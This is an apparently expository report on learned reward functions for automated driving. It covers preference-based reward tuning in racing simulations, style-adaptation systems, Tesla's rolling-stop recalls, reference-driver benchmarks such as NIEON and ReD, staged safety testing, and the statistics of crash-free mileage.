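Among individual rewards, a higher coefficient did not always mean a higher success rate. In the group without the coefficient, one person's reward led to success 99% of the time and the other four people's rewards never did, so the 20% comes from a single participant. One of those four failed rewards had a coefficient of 0.68. In the other group, a reward with a coefficient of 0.62 succeeded every time, as did the simulator's default reward, which has the same coefficient. Another participant's reward,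 which gave points only for a safe landing, had a coefficient of 0.73 but a success rate of 17%, probably because a lander that learns by trial and error rarely earns any points at first.

### Training on the coefficient

Because hand tuning took so many attempts, Muslimani and colleagues also trained rewards to maximise the coefficient directly. A plain count of agreements is no use for this, since a tiny change in a weight usually changes no ranking. They replaced the count with a smooth curve and called the result Soft-TAC:

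Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred drive 1 and −1 if they preferred drive 2, and α sets the steepness of the curve.

Soft-TAC and cross-entropy differ most on pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. If the drive a person rejected scores 5 points more than the one they chose, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, so the pair still strongly affects the weights. With α at 1, as in the experiments, the slope of Soft-TAC is only 0.0002.

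Ignoring such a pair helps if its label is a mistake. The researchers prove that, for a very steep curve, labelling errors do not change the best reward as long as each label is more likely right than wrong and some available reward fits all the correct labels. But Soft-TAC also largely ignores the pair if the label is correct and the reward misranks the pair because it has no feature for some danger.

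On the lander, rewards learned from the 148 comparisons led to success 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.29). All 20 learned rewards had coefficients of at least 0.80, but the default reward, with a coefficient of 0.62, produced better landers.

### Fast, aggressive and timid racing

The larger experiment used Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. For the fast driving style, the researchers recorded 56 solo runs by the game's built-in drivers and labelled 1,429 pairs automatically by lap time. They learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept the other weights fixed.

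| Reward | Progress weight | Mean lap time | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |

With cross-entropy, a few wrongly ranked pairs counteracted all the others, and the weight stalled at 0.5. The recorded runs used 19 cars, but the researchers trained and tested the new drivers on all 552 cars in the game. They also reused the learned rewards on a second track with more complex corners. Soft-TAC again gave the fastest laps, at 135.9 seconds, compared with 136.3 for the default and 137.4 for cross-entropy.

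For the other two styles, experts ranked 79 drives in small groups, from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. The researchers learned two weights, a reward for overtaking and a penalty for collisions. In the test, each car started last and raced 19 opponents for three laps. The table shows typical weights and the average number of events per race.

| Style and reward | Overtaking weight | Collision penalty | Collisions | Overtaking attempts | Times off the track |
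|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | Near 0 | 24.1 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | 0 | 19.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Aggressive, default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Timid, default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The timid Soft-TAC cars drove as intended, with fewer collisions, overtaking attempts and trips off the track than the default. The aggressive cars did not try to overtake more often than the default, although their overtaking weight was more than five times as large. They hit other cars and left the track more often, and finished no higher. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that spins and lost speed cancelled out any gain from driving more assertively. The only statistically clear difference between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy in these two styles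 was that the aggressive Soft-TAC cars left the track more often.

### What the racing results validate

The experiment shows that preferences can change a reward enough to change how a car drives, which goes further than a good fit to the labels. But the labels and the final measures are closely related. For fast driving, both are lap times. For the other styles, the main text says that the rankings followed behaviour such as collisions and leaving the track, while the appendix says that the experts judged from video alone. Either way, the final test counts the kinds of behaviour that the experts were ranking. A more independent test would show the trained cars to people who don't know which reward each one used and ask them to name the style.

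The researchers also used the same kinds of measures to choose which drivers to test. Training produces many versions of a driver, which differ even after learning has levelled off. For the aggressive style, the researchers discarded slow versions and those with fewer than seven overtaking attempts in a preliminary test. For the timid style, they kept the 15% with the fewest attempts. They then chose the most aggressive or most timid of the remaining versions.

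The default reward has the same weights in both conditions, but it averaged 9.3 collisions when the researchers selected for aggression and 4.4 when they selected for timidity. Selection alone therefore roughly doubled the number of collisions. With the Soft-TAC rewards the ratio was 24 to 1, so most of the contrast probably comes from the rewards.

The coefficient predicted these results poorly. In the fast condition, the lap times for Soft-TAC and cross-entropy differed by seven seconds, although their coefficients were 0.97 and 0.965. If there were no ties, that gap in the coefficient amounts to fewer than ten pairs out of 1,429.

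The timid Soft-TAC rewards produced the most timid cars, even though most of these rewards had a coefficient of −0.27, which means they matched the experts on only 37% of the pairs if there were no ties. The agreement may have been low because the researchers did not allow negative weights, so the reward could ignore overtaking but not penalise it. Its fixed weight on progress also still favoured faster drives.

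Learning one or two weights is also much easier than learning the 12 or 15 in the Volkswagen planners, where many combinations of weights can explain the same choices. In a racing game, an "aggressive" style can include 24 collisions in three laps. On a road, the planner's constraints should rule out any style that depends on contact, so an aggressive reward would have to produce different gaps, speeds and overtaking decisions.

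The length of the drives could also be a problem, because the experts judged whole drives of 2,040 to 12,407 time steps, while a road planner compares a few seconds at a time. When Muslimani and colleagues calculated the coefficient from segments of at least 500 steps, the results were similar to those from whole drives. With shorter segments, the rewards matched the experts' choices less well.

### Three systems for road driving

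Three systems from 2026 aim to produce driving styles for ordinary roads, but they define style differently. *Driving Like Yourself* tries to match one person's driving. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the passenger a slider for aggressiveness. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward to conversational instructions such as "I'm late for work" and also learns each driver's habits.

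| Study | How the researchers labelled style | Main baselines | Closed-loop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | By driver identity, with ten measured quantities | The model before adaptation, and ordinary fine-tuning | CARLA |
| Liu and colleagues | By a written rule that ranks pairs of moments | Imitation with no style control or with three fixed styles | MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator |
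| Wang and colleagues | By instruction: aggressive, neutral or conservative | Two other driving models, and their own model with fixed reward weights | Bench2Drive |

### Matching one person

In the study by Dong and colleagues, 50 people drove four routes of about a kilometre in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice, so the researchers could measure how much each driver varied between runs.

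They chose ten quantities to describe each drive from a longer list that included time to collision and lane changes per kilometre. To compare two sets of drives, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they match, and convert it into a similarity:

similarity = 1 / (1 + MMD)

The average similarity was 0.941 between drives by the same person and 0.681 between drives by different people. The researchers had kept the ten quantities that varied most between drivers, which makes different people look less similar but does not explain why each person was so consistent.

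Their "reward model" is a small network that estimates the ten quantities from a planned trajectory and a map of the scene. They then fine-tuned the last part of an existing driving model so that the estimates for its plans matched those for the driver's trajectories. The target is a specific value for each quantity, so more speed or more lane changes is not necessarily better.

This adaptation raised the average similarity to the driver from 0.665 to 0.680. A perfect copy would presumably reach about 0.941, so this closed only about 5% of the gap. Fine-tuning on the driver's recordings without the reward model reached 0.676. Models tuned to the broad categories of aggressive, normal or conservative driving scored between 0.61 and 0.62, which is worse than not adapting at all.

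In a separate comparison of training methods, the reward model scored 0.706, imitation 0.681, preference learning 0.680 and IRL 0.659. With only one average per method, we can't tell whether IRL came last because of the method itself or because of how the researchers set it up.

Of 50 people asked to choose between the original and the adapted model, 76% preferred the adapted one on one route and 72% on another. Adaptation also raised the driving score in CARLA from 58.2 to 70.1, so people may have preferred the adapted model because it drove better rather than because of its style. A more direct test of personal style would be whether each adapted model drives more like its own driver than like the other 49.

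### A slider for aggressiveness

*STAGE* had people drive in deliberately varied ways in MetaDrive. A rule then scored how aggressive individual moments were, giving more points for higher speed and more throttle. If another vehicle was within 20 m, the rule also added points for a smaller gap and a greater deviation from the lane. Using the Bradley–Terry model, a network learned a continuous style value from pairs of moments ranked by this rule.

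The learning therefore reproduces the preferences written into the rule, not those of a particular driver. The passenger sets a style value between −1 and 1, and a second part of the network imitates recorded driving of that style. The car does not maximise the style value, which would make it drive as aggressively as possible.

In 20 random scenes, the car safely completed an average of 92.1% of the route. A similar model with three fixed styles averaged 78.6%, and one without style control averaged 83.4%. The results varied so much between scenes (standard deviations of 20.1 and 28.6 percentage points) that the advantage over the fixed styles is suggestive at best. Liu and colleagues also credit the person at the slider, who could make the car more cautious when necessary.

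To test the match in style, the researchers calculated the style value throughout a human drive, gave those values to each model, and checked whether its driving followed them. *STAGE* followed them more closely than the model with fixed styles, which often jumped between categories. But each model's driving was scored by its own style module, and the target values came from the *STAGE* module. The test therefore shows that the slider works consistently by the system's own measure, but it doesn't show whether a passenger would recognise the style. The researchers acknowledge that the same setting can feel more aggressive in one situation than in another, so a passenger may have to keep adjusting it.

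### Rewards set by instruction

*Drive My Way* uses a reward with three parts:

R = wₛ × safety + wₑ × efficiency + w꜀ × comfort

For each instruction and traffic scene, a language model proposes the three weights, a minimum time to collision, a preferred speed, and limits on acceleration and steering. Experts review the proposals before training. This part of the reward is designed rather than learned from human driving, although the driving model is trained on it by reinforcement learning.

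The researchers tested the system on Bench2Drive and ended each run at the first collision. The table gives the result for aggressive instructions first, then for conservative ones.

| Model | Speed (m/s) | Travel time (s) | Distance to vehicle ahead (m) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, the model they started from | 7.7 / 7.2 | 25 / 33 | 26 / 29 | 66% / 66% |
| StyleDrive-like model | 7.2 / 6.8 | 28 / 30 | 25 / 27 | 61% / 62% |
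| Own model, fixed weights | 7.9 / 7.8 | 20 / 23 | 26 / 27 | 71% / 71% |
| Own model, weights set by instruction | 7.7 / 6.2 | 27 / 47 | 26 / 30 | 67% / 72% |

Changing the weights made the styles much more distinct. The difference in speed grew from 0.1 to 1.5 m/s, almost entirely because the conservative car slowed down. The aggressive car was slightly slower than with fixed weights and succeeded less often. The version with fixed weights already had different limits on time to collision and comfort for each style, so those limits alone had little effect on speed.

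To model long-term habits, Wang and colleagues recorded 30 drivers in 20 CARLA scenarios and had them fill in a questionnaire. The system learns to link each person's answers to how they drive. To test it, the researchers grouped the drivers by their recorded driving and counted how often the car's driving fell into the intended driver's group. It did so on 92% of test routes for two drivers from the training data and on 83% for two new drivers. An earlier method that adjusts only a preference for speed and comfort scored between 25% and 58%.

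Ten human evaluators also rated the similarity between the car and these four drivers at 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for the earlier method. But the group test covers only 12 routes per driver, and a car can fall into the right group without driving like that driver.

### Styles without a learned reward

Engineers can also produce distinct styles with a reward they design themselves. In *Crisp-Drive*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one driving model on a range of reward weights, including different penalties for collisions and leaving the lane, and select three settings as conservative, moderate and aggressive. On Bench2Drive, the aggressive setting scored 75 for overtaking and 45 for giving way, while the conservative one scored 45 and 65. A learned reward therefore has to offer more than distinct styles, such as a closer match to a particular driver or less work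 for the engineer.

Han and colleagues also tested the three settings on a small, low-speed vehicle in the real world, with 60 trials each. The vehicle's minimum clearance averaged 1.41 m in the conservative setting and 0.94 m in the aggressive one. It had seven collisions, five of them in the aggressive setting.

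## Is observed human driving the right target?

Observed human driving is a good target for habits that other road users rely on, such as how to merge or give way, but a poor one where most drivers break the rules. It isn't always what passengers want either. In one simulator study, people tended to prefer a calmer style than their own, although most believed they were choosing their own. Developers can also compare a car with a reference driver, a model of a careful and attentive human, but existing models cover emergencies much better than everyday driving.

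### Reasons to copy people

People on the road constantly guess what an automated car will do next. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which describes collisions involving Waymo's automated cars, stresses that such cars need to be predictable to other road users. A car that brakes where people normally keep going may be hit from behind, even if braking was lawful. *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, also treats driving as a social interaction. It lists politeness, fairness and short travel times among the expectations a car should meet, and says their importance depends partly on the local drivers.

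Engineers would struggle to write down everything people expect of a driver. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops in Britain, where 84 people discussed what makes a driver careful and competent. Participants often mentioned common sense and intuition, which the study describes as hard to measure. Some also thought that a driver can be too careful, or so polite that it confuses others. Recordings show how people strike these balances, but a learned reward can only reproduce them if its features measure the relevant aspects of driving.

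*Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) proposes that an automated car copy nearby drivers. If they all behave the same way, the car probably should too. For example, if every car ahead steers around the same patch, there may be a hazard that the automated car's sensors have missed. People in the paper's user study were surprisingly tolerant of the mistakes such a car might make. But copying nearby drivers would also make the car speed whenever they all do.

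Another argument is that passengers will trust a car more if it drives like a person. An experiment described in Science 2.0's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives little support to this idea. In the experiment, 43 people each took four rides through a warehouse laid out like a town centre. For half, the vehicle always stopped at junctions and edged forward as if to look. For the others, it drove straight through whenever its sensors and its communication with other vehicles indicated that the way was clear. Trust was slightly higher in the second group, but it rose in both groups, and the gap shrank over the four rides.

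### When most drivers break the rule

Many drivers don't stop at a stop sign if nobody else is there. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a collection of research on the subject, cites a 1988 study by McKelvie and Schamer in which compliance fell to 15% when no other vehicles were present.

A planner that learned from such drivers could be worse than they are. Suppose it has two candidates at an empty junction, stopping and rolling through, and the recorded drivers stopped 15% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL matches that share by making rolling through worth 1.73 more than stopping:

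p(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.73)) = 0.15

The planner takes the higher-value candidate, so the car rolls through every time unless a constraint prevents it. The Volkswagen reward has a feature that discourages creeping at stops, but its weight would come from the same drives. Maximising can also remove a bad habit. If only 40% of the drivers had rolled through, the car would always stop.

Speeding can be built into the reward before learning begins. If the desired speed is set to the highest speed in the recording, as in the Delft test, and that speed was over the limit, the reward penalises the car for obeying the limit, whatever the weight on the speed term.

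Even lawful human driving may not suit a machine, because the same gap carries a different risk for each. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 m before braking, while a car that reacts in half a second covers 15 m. The car could follow more closely than a person at the same risk of hitting the vehicle ahead, though the driver behind it would still react at human speed. At a crossing, the car may need a larger margin than a person because it may miss small cues about what someone is about to do. Participants in the British workshops valued eye contact and the ability to guess from such cues.

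### Tesla's rolling stops

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta), could roll through stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the function in detail. The car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if seven conditions were met:

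- The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
- The junction was an all-way stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

These conditions closely match what people do. In a 1986 study quoted in *Stop Sign Compliance*, most drivers stopped when another vehicle was around and merely slowed when the road seemed clear. Tesla also presented the function as a matter of style. According to The Drive, drivers who chose the "Average" or "Assertive" profile were told the car might perform rolling stops.

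Tesla introduced the function in October 2020. The company met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss it, and decided on January 20 to disable it through a software update. Tesla knew of no related crashes or injuries, and Insurance Journal (2022) quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying "there were no safety issues". But the recall report says that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. The conditions protect other people only if the car detects those people, and a full stop gives it more time to detect them.

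Engineers had programmed the rolling stop, so it did not come from a learned reward. But a reward learned from typical drivers could produce the same behaviour without anyone deciding on it, and regulators would have no list of conditions to read.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* records that a second recall followed in 2023, after NHTSA raised concerns about four kinds of road situation. The recall covered 362,758 cars, and the faults included incomplete stops and failures to follow speed limits, according to Fortune (2023). In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Tesla cars using the system, including running red lights. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that 2.9 million vehicles have the software. Neither case shows that the cars learned these faults from human drivers.

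### The style passengers want

A person's driving style, the style they think they have and the style they want as a passenger can all differ. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, measured all three in a driving simulator. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning at a junction. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same tasks in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

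The participants did not know that one of the styles was their own. To disguise it, the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed out wobbles in the steering. After each task, participants rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday preference and similarity to their own driving. The researchers gave each drive a defensiveness score based on measurements such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

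| Styles compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Actual and preferred | The preferred style was more defensive (p = 0.012) |
| Perceived and preferred | Strong correlation (0.86) |
| Actual and perceived | Much weaker correlation (0.40) |

On each task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own. Random guessing among four styles would be wrong 75% of the time, so participants did only somewhat better than chance. One participant complained that the car left more room than they would have, but it was replaying their own drive.

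Not all participants preferred calmer driving. Six of the 15 never preferred another style to their own, and the difference was statistically clear in only two of the four tasks. In the task with the slowing car, several participants had driven more cautiously than even the defensive car, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. Basu and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the situation.

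The study was also small, and twelve of the participants were between 18 and 24. The simulator did not move, which may have affected how fast the drives felt. The statistical test appears to treat each person's four tasks as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Because the study tested only four styles, it can't show how much calmer people want the car to be. The strong link between perceived and preferred style may exist partly because people like to think they drive the way they enjoy.

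Still, the study raises a problem for IRL, because demonstrations record only how a person drives. A questionnaire about driving habits captures how they think they drive. To learn what they want as a passenger, researchers have to let them experience and compare different drives, as in preference learning.

The newer simulator study by Dong and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it didn't offer participants a calmer version of their own driving.

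### A careful driver as the standard

A reference driver is a model of what a good human driver could have done in a given situation. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, argues that the reference must recognise a risk early and use every available manoeuvre, including braking and steering together. If the reference were unskilled, an unsafe car would pass the assessment.

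Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has used as a benchmark a model called NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no real driver performs at this level all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts, for example by running a red light. Waymo requires its system to match or beat NIEON across groups of similar scenarios, though not in every scenario.

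NIEON also has an advantage no human has. The researchers simulate it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and count only the best of the three outcomes, while a real driver has to choose one maneuver without knowing how it will turn out.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years in Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's system or NIEON in place of the driver who had to respond. Waymo's system prevented a crash in 12 of 16 conflicts and NIEON in 10. The system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. A difference of two crashes could easily be chance, but the system also had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every simulated event. The study did not test how well either would have avoided getting into the conflicts.

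In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, while ReD also models what they do and how they adjust as the situation changes. ReD needs no human annotation, so Waymo expects to be able to run it on thousands of scenarios.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how the model works. At each time step, it goes through the following stages:

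1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow. Below a threshold, it can't see the growth.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle and favours those that follow the rules of the road. Once the other driver breaks a rule, it takes further violations more seriously.
3. It checks how bad its current plan now looks, and adds this "surprise" to a running total.
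4. When the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the best expected outcome. Until then, it continues with the old plan.

If surprise builds up at 2 units per second and the threshold is 1, the model makes a new plan after half a second. At 0.5 units per second, it takes two seconds. The model therefore reacts faster to more urgent danger, as people do. It also includes a 0.2-second delay for moving the foot between the pedals.

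ReD scores outcomes by speed, lane position, harsh braking or steering, collisions and safety margins, much like the rewards in a planner. Schumann and colleagues set the parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency: a car ahead that brakes suddenly, and an oncoming car that swerves into the driver's lane. They then tested the same settings on a third kind, in which a car turns into the driver's path at a junction. The model's median reaction times in this test were usually within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a simulator.

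The model also reproduces human failures. When the oncoming car crossed at a medium angle, most people in the simulator collided with it, and so did the model in 82% of runs. Evaluating ten times as many plans reduced this to 52%. An automated car that can evaluate more plans might avoid some of these crashes, so matching ReD would be a low standard here. In the tests with a braking car ahead, the model collided only when it followed at half a second, because it needed about a second to react, so an average driver who follows that closely is a poor example to copy.

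ReD differs from an average driver mainly in never being distracted. The people whose behaviour it matches were not chosen for their skill, and about a tenth of those in one version of the junction test crashed without any noticeable reaction. The model assumes that other vehicles don't respond to its actions. The published tests involve one other vehicle at a time and do not cover pedestrians or bad weather. The model's assumptions about traffic rules and manners come from Britain and North America.

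In an independent study, *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested other reference drivers, the models in a United Nations regulation, and concluded that they need substantial improvement. One weakness is that the models don't properly reflect how urgent a situation is.

Reference drivers also provide little evidence about style. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise scenario-based testing in general for concentrating on collision avoidance instead of driving behaviour as a whole. A car could match ReD in every emergency and still tailgate, roll through stop signs or make its passengers sick. Recordings show driving style but contain few emergencies, so the two sources of evidence complement each other. When Schumann and colleagues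 tested a model trained on recorded driving in the scenario with the oncoming car, it did not capture human behaviour well.

### Whose driving to copy, and who decides

Whoever selects the recordings of human driving largely decides how the car will drive. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document about the current version of its system, describes a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Someone has to decide which driving counts as high quality, and that decision matters more than the amount of data.

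Excluding drivers who crashed is not enough to remove risky driving from the data. At one crash per 75,000 km, the rate that Knox and colleagues use for American drivers aged 16 and 17, a 5,000 km recording has about a 94% chance of being crash-free. The data would therefore still include nearly all of these teenagers, with their speeding and tailgating.

Engineers could instead remove individual moments when a driver breaks a rule. At the empty stop sign, that would discard 85% of the approaches, and the rest might be unusual, for example if the driver stopped for a pedestrian the sensors missed. It would be simpler to make a full stop a fixed constraint and use the recordings to learn how gently to brake for it.

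One participant in the British workshops suggested basing the standard on an advanced driving test instead, and some non-drivers described a competent driver as someone who drives like an instructor. Recording people who have passed such a test would at least give a target that outsiders can check. The target would still have to match local rules, since North American drivers are often allowed to turn right at a red light and European rules differ.

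The same workshops show why makers and their customers shouldn't choose alone. Most of the drivers thought the majority of British drivers are careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Most participants rejected the average driver as a standard for automated cars and wanted the government, not the industry, to set it. The groups were not a representative sample, but they included people who have to live with the cars without riding in them.

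Passengers may also ask for driving that others would not accept. Days after NHTSA opened its 2025 investigation, Tesla released a profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its "Hurry" profile. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) reports that Tesla promoted the profile for people running late.

Public authorities could reasonably set the limits and let passengers choose a driving style within them. This works for stop signs and speed limits, where the rule is clear, but it is harder for following distance or merging, where the law often leaves more to judgement and a passenger's choice affects other drivers. The workshop participants' standard of "careful and competent" driving was also vague. Some thought it should mean better than the top 5% of drivers, while others thought it described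 about half of all drivers.

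## What evidence is needed before such a car drives on public roads?

A car with a learned reward should pass a series of tests, each closer to ordinary traffic than the last, and its developers should decide in advance which results would halt testing. Test driving alone can't provide enough evidence. A car has to drive about 3 million km without a crash to show that it crashes less than once per million km, and a change in the reward weights can invalidate part of that evidence. The rules that the United Nations adopted in June 2026 rely mainly on a documented argument that the driving system as a whole is safe.

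### Seven stages of testing

No regulation prescribes exactly these stages, but the order lets developers find many faults before they put anyone at risk.

| Stage | What it can show about the reward | What it cannot show | A result that should stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of unseen recordings | Whether it selects trajectories near the human's on new roads | Whether small errors build up | It is no closer to the human than the expert-tuned reward, or it scores a crash above a safe candidate |
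| Closed-loop simulation with reacting traffic | What driving it produces over several minutes | How real people would react | More crashes or tailgating than with the expert-tuned reward |
| Rare and dangerous scenarios | What it selects when time is short or every option has a cost | How often such scenes occur | A crash when the planner had a safe candidate |
| Closed track | How its choices feel to a passenger, and whether the real car can carry them out | How it copes with ordinary traffic | The car brakes or steers so differently from the simulation that the earlier results no longer apply |
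| Public road with a safety driver | How its driving fits in with real traffic | How often the car would crash on its own | A takeover for a fault that the simulation should have revealed |
| Limited driverless service | Whether the driving is acceptable when nobody on board can intervene | How it drives on other roads or in other weather | A crash that the car caused, or the same dangerous mistake twice |
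| Monitoring of the whole fleet | Rare faults, and problems with new kinds of traffic | Whether the reward or another part caused a fault, without further analysis | A crash rate above the limit, or a dangerous fault that every car shares |

Developers should set numerical thresholds for stopping before each stage begins, and keep some scenes for a final test. If a bad reward has a 5% chance of passing a simulation test by luck, and engineers try ten equally bad versions on separate sets of scenes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

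The third stage is deliberately more dangerous than ordinary driving, so its crash rate is a poor estimate of the rate on public roads until engineers weight each scene by how often it occurs. A scene that a car meets once per 100,000 km, and in which it crashes 2% of the time, adds one crash per 5 million km. The weighted total excludes crashes in scenes that nobody thought to test.

A safety driver protects the public, but after a takeover nobody knows whether the car would have crashed. Engineers can continue the scene in simulation from that moment, though the outcome depends on how they model the other road users. The number of takeovers also depends on how cautious the safety driver is. To compare two reward functions fairly, a developer could assign them to cars at random and not tell the drivers which one is active.

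### A learned reward on the Las Vegas Strip

A team at the self-driving car company Motional took a learned reward to the fifth stage. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe their planner, DriveIRL, as the first to use IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. In a typical scene, it generates 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, from hard braking (−5 m/s²) to moderate acceleration (1.5 m/s²). A safety filter removes those that might lead to a collision. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the best score.

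The researchers trained the network with maximum entropy IRL on 182,032 11-second scenes (556 hours) from central Las Vegas. They mainly wanted the car to learn how to follow traffic, so they removed scenes in which the driver changed lanes. The data therefore contain nothing about when to overtake.

The network's inputs include time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead and its speed, jerk, lateral acceleration and the speed limit. These are close to the features that Siebinga and colleagues recommended after the Delft crashes. In a closed-loop test on 1,000 scenes, removing time to collision raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5% and the tailgating rate from 1.5% to 7%. This is direct evidence that the choice of features can affect how often a car with a learned reward crashes. It doesn't repeat the Delft test, because the network still had the distance to the vehicle ahead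 and its relative speed.

Phan-Minh and colleagues then compared DriveIRL with two simple baselines on 3,000 other 10-second scenes. One was the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, and the other kept a constant speed. The surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded drives.

| Planner | Distance from the human drive | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score |
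|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 2.20 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.815 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 2.35 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.830 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.48 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.898 |
| Constant speed | 3.96 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 0.992 |

The learned reward matched the human's driving about twice as closely as the formula did, even without the filter. The difference in collisions is much less certain. If the rates are shares of scenes, the car collided in about 9 scenes with the learned reward alone and about 15 with the formula, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test also covers little more than eight hours of driving. Because the recorded vehicles could not react, the researchers treat their safety scores as a lower bound.

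The comparison does not include an expert-tuned reward, so it can't show whether learning beat hand tuning. DriveIRL also had room to improve, since its distance from the human was 1.22 in a test on six-second scenes, while the closest candidates were at 0.31.

Before driving on public roads, the team tested the planner in a simulation of the Strip and on private courses. On the Strip, a trained operator sat behind the wheel and had to take over at construction zones and bus stops, and when the car had to give way to emergency vehicles. Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and every takeover was mandatory.

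These distances are too short to show that the filter helped. If it had made no difference, there would have been a 31% chance of both unwanted incidents happening in the unfiltered miles. The road test does show that a car using a learned reward can handle heavy traffic and cars cutting in, at least for a few miles with someone ready to intervene.

In a more recent real-world test, *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an unmanned ground vehicle while a person stood by to correct it. After each correction, their method gives the person's action a value of 1 and the vehicle's own action a value of −1, then spreads these values to moments without corrections. The vehicle still learns to maximise a value that comes from human behaviour, so someone has to check that value even though Li and colleagues call the method "reward-free". The corrections can't serve as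 an independent test, because the vehicle trained on them. The vehicle's driving also changes throughout training, so the early kilometres are weak evidence about the final version.

The 2026 tests of *Crisp-Drive* used a small, slow vehicle and hand-chosen reward weights. Neither study tested a reward inferred from recorded driving, so the Las Vegas results remain more relevant, despite the short distance.

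### How far must a car drive without crashing?

Suppose crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of r per kilometre. The probability of driving n km without a crash is then exp(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a crash-free test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

exp(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A car that has covered 3 million km without a crash has an upper bound on its crash rate of one per million km. If it crashes once during the test, it needs 4.7 million km to reach the same bound, and if it crashes twice, it needs 6.3 million km.

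For the 6.9 filtered miles in Las Vegas, the formula gives an upper bound of one unwanted takeover every 2.3 miles. Even if Baidu's cars had no crashes in their roughly 40,000 km on roads, the upper bound would be about one crash per 13,000 km. A developer would need 225,000 crash-free kilometres to show that a car crashes less often than American drivers aged 16 and 17, who have one police-reported crash per 75,000 km.

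A good car can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is one crash per 2 million km, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million km without a crash. Even a car that is ten times as safe as required fails about a quarter of the time. A reliable test therefore has to cover a longer distance and allow a few crashes.

Deaths are rarer still. To show that it meets a limit of one fatal crash per 100 million km, the car needs to drive 300 million km without one. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 500 km a day, would take more than 16 years to cover that distance.

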